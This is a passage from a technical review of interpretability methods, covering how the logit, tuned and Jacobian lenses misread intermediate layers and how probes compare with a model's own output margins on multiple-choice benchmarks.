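In BBQ, "undetermined" is an option in every question, so it would have to be correct in a third of them to balance the answer key. Researchers would have to drop half the ambiguous questions, or a quarter of the dataset. A probe could still score 67 percent by telling ambiguous contexts from unambiguous ones and guessing between the two people in the unambiguous ones. Matching answers on popularity has greater drawbacks, because researchers have to choose a collection of texts to measure popularity in, and they may remove the questions on which a popular falsehood misleads the model.

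Holding out answers as well as questions tests whether a probe works on answers it has never seen marked as correct. For birthplaces, researchers could train the probe on questions about people born in one set of cities and test it on people born in another. The test cities must not appear as wrong options during training either, or the probe may learn to reject them. Holding out answers reduces the training data and makes the test harder, so a lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar subject matter.

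BBQ allows only a weak version of this control. Training without "undetermined" questions would teach the probe never to choose that answer, and holding out some of the ten phrases would leave others with the same meaning in the training data. New items like Parrish and colleagues' fillers would be more informative because they reverse the link between length and answer. But people have to write and check them, and with only 36 items of each kind, chance could easily move a score by eight points.

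## How the logit lens misreads early layers

The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations that later layers have yet to change. The answer letter with the highest score may reflect that mismatch more than anything the model has computed about the question. The lens isn't trained on an answer key, so these errors don't come from learning which answers are frequent in a benchmark.

### Leaving out the later layers

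The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. By the middle layers, the lens usually ranked the model's eventual output token near the top. In very early layers, it sometimes produced unrelated words such as "Garland".

The formula follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. If $F_j$ is what layer $j$ adds, the model's final logits can be written in terms of the activation at any earlier layer $l$:

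$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero, which leaves $W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_l)$.

Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why the logit lens works at all. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that removing any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely worsened its predictions. But applying the logit lens at an early layer removes all the later layers at once.

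### Why early activations don't fit the unembedding

Belrose and colleagues describe three ways in which an early activation can differ from what the unembedding expects.

The later layers may add something that is not zero on average, such as roughly the same vector for every input. The unembedding was trained with that vector present. The logit lens applies the unembedding before the vector is added, so some tokens score too high and others too low, whatever the question.

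A few of an activation's thousands of dimensions may also vary far more than the rest. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two such dimensions. The normalisation step divides the whole vector by a measure of its spread, so two very large values can shrink the influence of all the others. These dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, so the distortion varies by layer.

The covariance of the activations changes with depth, so different numbers rise and fall together at different layers. The further apart two layers are, the less similar their covariance, and it often changes sharply at the last layer. When the unembedding is applied to an early layer, it may therefore read a combination of numbers that does not yet carry the information it carries at the last layer.

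To measure the resulting bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token $v$ over a large body of text, once for the model's output, $p(v)$, and once for the lens at layer $l$, $q_l(v)$. They then computed

$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, and $D$ would be zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, $D$ was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A typical token therefore got only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the average probability that the model gives it. By comparison, the outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens was this biased even though the researchers had kept GPT-Neo's last layer in place, as nostalgebraist had proposed to make the lens work better on this family of models.

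The lens fails worse on some models than others. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token is often the one the model has just read. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested newer models by checking whether the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice. They included it 40 percent of the time in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, but never before layer 19 in Kimi-Audio. Some researchers avoid early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

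A multiple-choice reading can hide these failures. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top tokens in early layers mostly come from outside the 1,000 most frequent ones. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that most of the vocabulary lies outside that group. Anyone who saw such a token ranked first would distrust the reading. But if researchers compare only the scores for A, B, C and D, one letter has to come first, even when all four rank far below thousands of irrelevant tokens.

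### A constant preference for "A"

A biased lens can seem to recover answers that the model loses, as in this invented example. Suppose at layer 10 the lens scores A about three logits higher than the other letters on every question. Three logits are 4.3 bits, about the size of the bias in GPT-Neo, although Belrose and colleagues measured that bias over the whole vocabulary, not between answer letters. The table shows a question where the correct answer is A but the model answers C.

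| | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens scores for this question | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | A |
| Mean lens scores over all questions | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Difference | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | C |

The lens ranks the correct answer, A, first by a wide margin at layer 10, but this isn't good evidence that the model represented the answer there and lost it later. A scores slightly lower on this question than it usually does, and the only letter that scores higher than usual is C, the model's own wrong answer.

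Suppose the model answers 400 such questions. Each letter is the correct answer to 100 of them, and the model gets 40 of each 100 wrong. If the scores vary between questions by less than the offset, the lens always picks A. It is then right on all 100 questions whose answer is A, including the 40 that the model gets wrong. Someone who looks only at those 40 will see a correct answer in the middle of the network and a wrong one at the end on each of them.

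If the answer key is balanced, accuracy over all the questions is at the chance level of 25 percent, which shows that the lens is not reading the correct answers. Accuracy may not reveal this if the key is unbalanced, as in V*Bench, where always answering A scores 37 percent.

Subtracting each letter's mean score at that layer approximately removes the constant preference, and it needs no answer key. If the remaining variation is unrelated to the correct answer, the lens will then be right on about 10 of the 40 questions instead of all of them. The correction is not exact because the normalisation divides each activation by its own spread, so a constant offset in the activations does not produce exactly the same offset in every set of scores. If A really is correct more often, the subtraction may also remove some of the model's real signal about the answer. Presenting every question with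 its options in several orders is a useful second check, because a lens reading biased toward one letter will stay on that letter when the correct option moves to another.

When the model gets a four-choice question wrong, a random letter has a one-in-four chance of being correct. If researchers count only the errors where the lens disagrees with the model, the chance level rises to one in three, because the model's wrong letter is excluded and the correct answer is among the other three.

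### Choosing the layer afterwards

A lens gives a reading at every layer, which means many chances to find the correct answer. If the top letter is an independent random guess at each of five layers, the correct letter comes first at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$$

If the lens ranked the answers at random, a researcher who counts an answer as present whenever some layer ranks it first would still find the correct one in 76 percent of questions. Readings at neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent guesses than layers. Each wrong letter would also come first at some layer in 76 percent of questions, so a wrong letter can serve as a control. On questions that the model gets wrong, researchers can count how often the correct letter comes first at some layer and how often a wrong letter that the model did not choose does. Only the amount by which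 the first count exceeds the second is evidence about the correct answer.

Picking one layer for the whole benchmark inflates the result much less. With 200 questions, a score of 25 percent typically varies by about three points by chance. The best of five independent layers would score around 29 percent on average, and the best of 32 around 31 percent. Choosing the layer on separate questions, as Park and colleagues did for their probes, removes this inflation.

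The logit lens is also a poor guide to which layer matters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared several lenses with the measured effects of interventions at each layer of LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-70B. Trained lenses selected the layer with the largest effect or one next to it. The logit lens selected the final layer because its profile rose steadily to that point, but the largest effect was at an earlier layer.

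### Contrasting early and late layers

Some methods use early readings to improve the model's answers. The best known is DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges in later layers, so a token whose probability rises sharply between an early layer and the last is more likely to be factual. At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose logit-lens probabilities $q_l$ differ most from the final ones $q_L$, and scores each token $x$ by

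$$s(x) = \log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_l(x)}$$

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found an error in how the original study used these scores on TruthfulQA. In this version of the test, researchers add up the scores of the tokens in each option's text and take the option with the highest total. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total. But DoLa's scores were all positive, so every extra token raised it. For example, an option of 14 tokens scoring 4 each gets 56 and beats an option of 10 tokens scoring 5 each, which gets 50. This bias toward longer options helps whenever the correct option is the longest, a surface cue that the benchmark contains.

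To correct the error, Da Silva and colleagues used a softmax to convert the scores to probabilities before summing their logarithms. They also tested whether length alone could produce the gains. They took only the final layer's logits, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. A softmax would have cancelled the shift and the added 20, so these can affect the result only by favoring longer options. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the correct option had the highest score.

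| Model | Model alone | DoLa, original scoring | DoLa, corrected | Final layer plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 25.7 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 32.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 34.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 35.5 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 34.4 |
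| Llama 2 70B | 35.0 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 40.4 |

With the original scoring, DoLa seems to help six of the seven smaller models. But adding a constant to the final layer, with no contrast between layers, does better than this version of DoLa on all ten models. After the correction, the gains on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo almost disappear.

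Llama 7B is an exception, and it belongs to the only model family that Chuang and colleagues had tested. Its accuracy gain remains after the correction, but in only one of the nine settings that Da Silva and colleagues tried. Each setting combined a choice of candidate layers with a threshold for discarding unlikely tokens, and the other eight scored below the model alone. On another measure, the share of the total score that goes to true answers, Llama 7B rose from 40.6 to 61.8 percent with the original scoring and to 52.0 percent with the corrected scoring, so about half of that gain remains.

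On TruthfulQA, the lens shows low probabilities in early layers for the tokens of both correct and incorrect answers, and both start to rise at the same layer. Dividing by the early probabilities therefore does little to show which answer is true.

### Comparing words on image patches

The bias can also make a model appear to recognise something later than it does. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers, using a small trained adapter that turns each image patch into a vector the language model processes like a token. In early layers, the logit lens scored "grass" above "dog" on patches all over a photo of a dog on grass. "Dog" began to score higher on the dog's own patches only in the middle layers, which makes the language model appear to recognise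 the dog about halfway through.

To test whether the lens simply prefers some words, Lee and colleagues took six images of dogs and six of cats, and computed

$$m = P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”} \mid \text{dog patch}) - P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”} \mid \text{cat patch})$$

A lens that always favors "dog" is right on every dog patch, but its margin $m$ is zero. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" even on the cat patches until about layer 45. Its margin was small and unstable until about layer 50, and fell to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43.

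The same calculation works for answer letters. Researchers can measure how often the lens ranks A first when A is correct, then subtract how often it ranks A first when the correct answer is B, C or D. For the lens that always ranks A first, both rates are 100 percent, so the difference is zero.

### Answers that the lens can't read

An early layer may contain the answer even when the logit lens reads it poorly. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Nostalgebraist had already given the basic argument in *interpreting GPT*. If each layer of a model rotated the vector before doing anything else, and the later layers were adjusted to match, the model would compute the same outputs as before and lose no information, but its early activations would make no sense when multiplied by the unembedding. A probe could undo the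 rotation because it learns its own weights.

GLM-5.2 seems to be a real example of this. Its image vectors start out no more similar to the model's word vectors than random vectors are. Lee and colleagues therefore also used a Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an early activation would change a word's final logit, then scores the activation along that direction. With this lens, they could tell dogs and cats apart starting at the first layer. A linear probe on the adapter's output also separated the main object from the background with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. They concluded that the adapter already supplies the concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary.

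Because the probe was trained on labels, some of its success may come from that training rather than from the model. The Jacobian lens includes the average effect of the later layers, so it may attribute to an early layer a distinction that only the later layers turn into a word. In smaller models (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), the Jacobian lens found no comparable early signal, and it did worse than the logit lens in late layers.

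Sometimes the information is at a different token position from the one being read. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that mentions what people mean by "plasma" and then repeats the phrase leading up to the word. The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, though, the word's score had stayed unusually high. The model may have kept the word there and copied it to the final position late. If so, the lens correctly showed that the word had not yet reached the final position in earlier layers.

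The logit lens misses information even in GPT-2, where it works best. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) used 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text to compare it with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. The table shows how often each lens ranked the actual next token first in GPT-2 Small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Layer | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
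| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

At layer 3, the logit lens recovers fewer than half as many correct tokens as the tuned lens. It therefore tends to make the model's predictions appear to form in later layers than they do.

The logit lens can also be wrong about which questions a model settles in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer to each question stopped changing. They expected questions learned later in training to settle in later layers. On a task about recognising duplicate questions, the correlation between when a question was learned and the layer where its answer settled was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, as if questions learned later settled in earlier layers. The logit lens gave the higher correlation on only three of the eleven tasks.

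## What the tuned lens corrects and what its training adds

The logit lens misreads early activations because it applies the unembedding before later layers have put them in the right form. The tuned lens converts the activations to that form before applying the unembedding. But researchers have to train this conversion on the model's final output, and the training can add conclusions that the model had not yet reached at the layer being read.

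### A correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues give each layer $l$ a square matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, and compute

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

If $A_l$ leaves the activation unchanged and $b_l$ is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens, and training starts from there. The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix $A_l$ can shrink outsized dimensions and rearrange the others to match the last layer. The tuned lens uses the model's own unembedding $W_U$ without changing it.

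Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average divergence between the model's final output $p$ and the lens reading at the same token position:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}\right]$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on ordinary text for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total.

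In "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens", the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity expresses uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely candidates. The tuned lens also had much less of the bias that the logit lens shows on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The gains can be large for factual prompts too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". At layer 22, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first for 26.0 percent of the geography prompts, and the tuned lens did so for 69.8 percent.

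A correction trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a small loss. Belrose and colleagues found that the loss was larger between layers whose activations had less similar covariance (correlation −0.78). This suggests that much of what the lens learns is a correction for how the form of the activations changes across layers. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

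### Tests of whether the lens reads what the model uses

A lens could match the model's output by reading features that merely accompany the ones the model uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Find the direction in the activations whose removal changes the lens reading most. Removing a direction means setting the activation's component along it to its average value.
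2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and continue in the same way.
3. Remove each direction from the model's own activations and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

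A second test compared changes in the lens reading with changes in the model's output. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the activation's component along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The resulting changes in the reading and the output were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

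Neither test shows whether the lens computes an answer at an earlier layer than the model does. Suppose an activation represents "France" and "capital", and only later layers combine them into "Paris". A tuned lens may have learned to make the same combination. Removing "France" would then change the lens reading and the model's output in the same way, so the lens would pass both tests even though the model had not yet computed "Paris" at that layer.

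### A forecast of the model's output

The training loss makes running ahead likely. If a lens could compute any function of the activation, its loss would be lowest with

$$q_l^*(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(v) \mid h_l = h\big]$$

The ideal reading of an activation $h$ is the average final output among all cases with that activation. This reading is a forecast, because later attention layers bring in information from other token positions, so $h$ alone does not determine the final output. The actual tuned lens approximates this forecast as well as a matrix and a vector allow.

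The tuned lens is trained without an answer key, so it cannot learn that "undetermined" is correct in half of BBQ's questions, or that negated answers tend to be true in TruthfulQA. Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's output gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned. This is an advantage over a knowledge probe. But the training does reward shortcuts for what the later layers compute, and the lens has many parameters with which to learn them. For activations of 4,096 numbers, $A_l$ has 16.8 million entries, about a thousand times as many as a linear probe for four options.

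A shortcut can be right more often than the model. Suppose a model names the correct capital for 90 of 100 countries, and something in the late layers makes the answer wrong for the other ten. At an earlier layer, all 100 activations represent the country and the request for a capital. A lens trained on such cases would learn the usual output and could name the correct capital for all 100.

Billa's results may contain an example. Gemma's own next token was correct on 60.1 percent of the geography prompts, almost ten points below the tuned lens's accuracy at layer 22. If both figures cover the same prompts, the lens was right on at least 24 percent of the model's errors. Gemma may have computed these answers by layer 22 and lost them afterwards, or the lens may have completed them. Some of the errors may also be valid continuations, since continuing "Japan is located in" with "the" counts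 as wrong.

The same question applies to Belrose and colleagues' experiment with misleading examples. They gave three models prompts with wrongly labelled examples, followed by a new case to label. On one task, the tuned lens's calibrated accuracy reached about 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Much of the wrong examples' effect on accuracy evidently occurred in the later layers. But the lens was trained on ordinary text, where wrongly labelled examples are presumably rare, so it could predict the correct label from information in the activation even if the model had not yet chosen a label.

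### Common words in early layers

When an activation contains almost no information about the model's final output, the best forecast is close to the model's average output over all text. The vector $b_l$ alone can approximate this average. The top token will then be a very common one, such as "the" or a comma.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens favored common tokens in the early layers of four models. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used the lens to read each layer's top candidate for the next token. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. About 80 percent of these early candidates had changed by the last layer. They concluded that early layers make "statistical guesses" from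 word frequency and that later layers refine them. With the logit lens, by contrast, the top candidates in early layers were mostly rare tokens.

Gupta and colleagues gave several reasons to think the tuned lens itself does not cause the pattern. First, the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability in early layers as the model does in its final output, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little. But the training loss pushes the lens toward this match whatever the early layers contain. A correct average also doesn't prevent a common token from ranking first too often. If "the" has a probability of 5 percent at every position and all other tokens have less, "the" is the top candidate every time, even if its average probability is right.

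They also argued that a bias from the training loss should appear at all layers, because every layer's lens is trained with the same loss. That holds for a constant bias, but a lens that predicts common tokens when it can decode little else would do so mainly in early layers, which is what they observed.

In their most informative check, they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top candidate. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on how often "the" itself occurs in training. However, all tokens share the same $A_l$ and $b_l$, so what the lens learned from "a", "of" and other common words could also have raised the score of "the". Reducing the weight of all common tokens together would be a stronger test.

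Together, the checks make it plausible that the early activations support little more than a guess at a common word, but they do not show that the model makes this guess or that its later layers start from it.

The same fallback can affect multiple-choice readings. Gupta and colleagues gave the models MMLU questions after four solved examples. In the tuned lens, the valid letters rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers and then kept changing order. Pythia's middle layers leaned toward "A". Because "A" is also a common English word, a lens trained on ordinary text may rank it first when it cannot distinguish the options. On a sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. Subtracting each letter's mean score is therefore a sensible precaution with the tuned lens too.

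One experiment tested the first stage without a lens by taking the activation at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserting it at the same layer of an MMLU prompt. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late because invalid answers such as "neutral" remained among the top tokens. The experiment supports the claim that the model settles on a set of possible answers before it chooses one, but it doesn't show when the correct option becomes more likely than the others.

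### The Jacobian lens

A lens can also take account of later layers without being fitted to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, the kind of reader that Lee and colleagues used on GLM-5.2. For each layer, it averages the effects of small changes in the activation on the last layer over 1,000 prompts, all token positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

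$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right] \qquad q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the activation unchanged.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that are always equal in the training text, and the later layers give some token the score $2x$ without using $y$. A tuned lens could learn $2x$, $x+y$ or $2y$, since all three match the output perfectly on that text. The Jacobian lens reads only $x$, because the Jacobian is 2 for $x$ and 0 for $y$. On an unusual question where $y$ reflects the correct answer and $x$ a wrong one, the tuned lens might show the correct answer although the model does not use $y$. Belrose and colleagues' first test would detect a direction that the tuned lens reads but the model does not use, and they found none at the layer described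 above.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" at middle layers, "seven" at later ones and, in the final layers, the next piece of the word being copied. They report that on such prompts the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output without showing the intermediate results. They found it less useful than either of the other lenses for inspecting internal computation.

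The tuned lens's training loss explains why this would happen. While the model is copying "crookedly", the best forecast is the next piece of that word, and any probability given to "nine" raises the loss. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the tuned lens should therefore tend to show answer letters just before the answer, while the Jacobian lens might also show the content of an option.

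Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions that the Jacobian lens reads affect the model's output. They prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". Across categories, the swap moved the new item into the top five outputs 88 percent of the time. Some effect was to be expected, since the directions come from measured effects on the output.

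Because $J_l$ includes the average effect of the later layers, the Jacobian lens too can show an answer before the model has computed it. It can also miss information whose effect depends on the context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions with large effects that stay similar across prompts and token positions. A direction meaning "the first option is correct" should lead to "A" in one prompt and "1" in another, so its effects would partly cancel in the average. The paper also proves that a direction favoured by the lens may account for arbitrarily little of the variation in the activations. In Sonnet 4.5, combinations of a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. An answer that the lens does not show may still be present in the remaining variance.

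It is also unsettled how much each distance between tokens should count. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest effects are concentrated on nearby tokens and at a few special positions. It proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs of positions and treating the rest as noise.

### Choosing a layer for steering

Billa compared the logit lens and the tuned lens as ways to choose which layer of a model to steer. Steering adds a vector to an activation to make a particular output more likely. For each of five kinds of prompt, he computed the vector by subtracting the average activation for other answers from the average for a target answer. He then steered Gemma 2 2B at every layer and compared the effect at the layer where each lens was most accurate with the effect at the best layer.

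| Prompts | Best layer | Logit lens's layer | Share of best effect (%) | Tuned lens's layer | Share of best effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100 | 21 | 8 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100 | 25 | −2 |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100 | 21 | 47 |
| Word forms and opposites | 23 | 24 | 99.7 | 22 | 88 |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1 | 22 | 100 |

The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or nearly the best for steering on every kind of prompt except geography. Billa's explanation is that the added vector is decoded by the model's own unembedding, as in the logit lens, without the tuned lens's correction. The result therefore concerns where simple steering affects the output. An answer could already be present at layer 21 in a form that the tuned lens decodes correctly but simple steering cannot yet use. Billa considers the tuned lens more informative about when a concept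 first appears. It placed that point two to five layers earlier than the logit lens did, which could reflect better decoding, prediction of an answer the model has not yet computed, or some of both.

The comparison is also small. The vectors for analogies, word forms and sequences came from only three, four and ten prompts with the target answer, respectively. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* found the reverse in LLaMA 3, where trained lenses came closer than the logit lens to the layer with the largest effect. So neither lens is the better guide for every model and intervention.

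### A correct reading on a question the model gets wrong

When the logit lens shows the correct answer, and a constant preference for that token isn't responsible, the activation already points toward the token in a form that the unembedding can decode. No trained shortcut could have completed the answer, and if the model still answers wrongly, later layers must have moved the output away from it. Such readings were rare in Billa's study. Even at the best layer, the logit lens ranked the correct token first in the whole vocabulary on only 0 to 17 percent of the prompts that Gemma got wrong, depending on the kind of prompt.

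A correct reading from the tuned lens means that similar activations usually, but not always, lead the model to the correct answer. Suppose the lens gives the correct letter a probability of 70 percent at a middle layer on each of 100 questions. If its probabilities are accurate, the model will choose another letter on about 30 of them. On those 30, the model will seem to have lost the correct answer, when in fact the lens's prediction was uncertain.

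If the model chose another letter on 30 of 100 questions where the lens had given the correct one a 95 percent probability, that would be more telling. Since the lens was trained on ordinary text, researchers would first have to check its probabilities on multiple-choice prompts. They can compare them with the model's own answers to separate questions, without an answer key. Even then, an excess of changed answers could mean that the late layers had behaved unusually on these questions, and the lens might still have completed the earlier answer itself.

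When the Jacobian lens reads the correct answer from an activation, something in that activation tends to make the model say that answer, now or later. The prompt contains the text of every option, so the model may be ready to mention several of them without having chosen any. Wrong options that the model did not choose can serve as a control, as they do for the logit lens.

Agreement between lenses helps rule out errors specific to one of them. But all three use the same normalisation and unembedding, and the tuned and Jacobian lenses can predict what later layers usually do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent readings would be.

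## Comparing a probe with the model's own output scores

A model's answer shows only which of its logits is highest, but the other logits and the differences between them can contain more information. A model may therefore answer wrongly even though its logits separate correct from incorrect statements well. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may add nothing to the information in the logits, so researchers have to compare it with the logits too.

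### Correct ranking with a misplaced threshold

For questions answered with YES or NO, the output margin is the difference between the two logits:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = u \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

Here $u$ is the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero. In this invented example, a model judges six conclusions, three of which are valid.

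| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.4 | YES | NO |

The model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold to 3.5 makes five of the six answers correct. A probe with an AUC of 0.89 would seem to reveal hidden knowledge if researchers compared it only with the model's answers.

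When a question has more than two options, a constant added to one option's logit acts as a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B chose "undetermined" on only 13 percent of BBQ-Age questions, although it is the correct answer to half of them. Researchers could add a constant to the logit of whichever symbol labels "undetermined", fit that constant on training questions, and check how much of the probe's 29-point gain remains.

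### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found almost exactly this pattern in a real model. They used 600 short arguments combining 30 logical structures with 20 topics. In each prompt, they gave the model the premises and a candidate conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single change in meaning. In 527 of the 600 false conclusions, the change turns a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse.

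Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that the researchers generated using fixed rules.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964 and its accuracy was 89.8 percent. The output margin, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.887. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

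Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold for the margin, again testing it only on structures they had not used to fit it. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent, closing 31 of the 39.8 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's. The threshold is a single number applied to every question, so the ranking of questions by margin must have come from the model. The probe's accuracy is harder to attribute to the model because a probe has enough weights to compute some answers itself.

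Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. An established method that estimates the offset from prompts without real content reached only 55.9 percent accuracy. The threshold also depends on the wording of the question. A threshold set on one phrasing and applied to another gave 77 to 83 percent accuracy when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 percent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

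Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the margin's AUC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margins reaches that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation.

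Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly true by construction, because a forced choice depends on the sign of the margin. These changes could also have affected how well the margin ranks the conclusions, but within each model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did.

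### The gap in larger models

In larger Qwen3 models, the margin is almost as good as the probe.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
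| Probe's lead over margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

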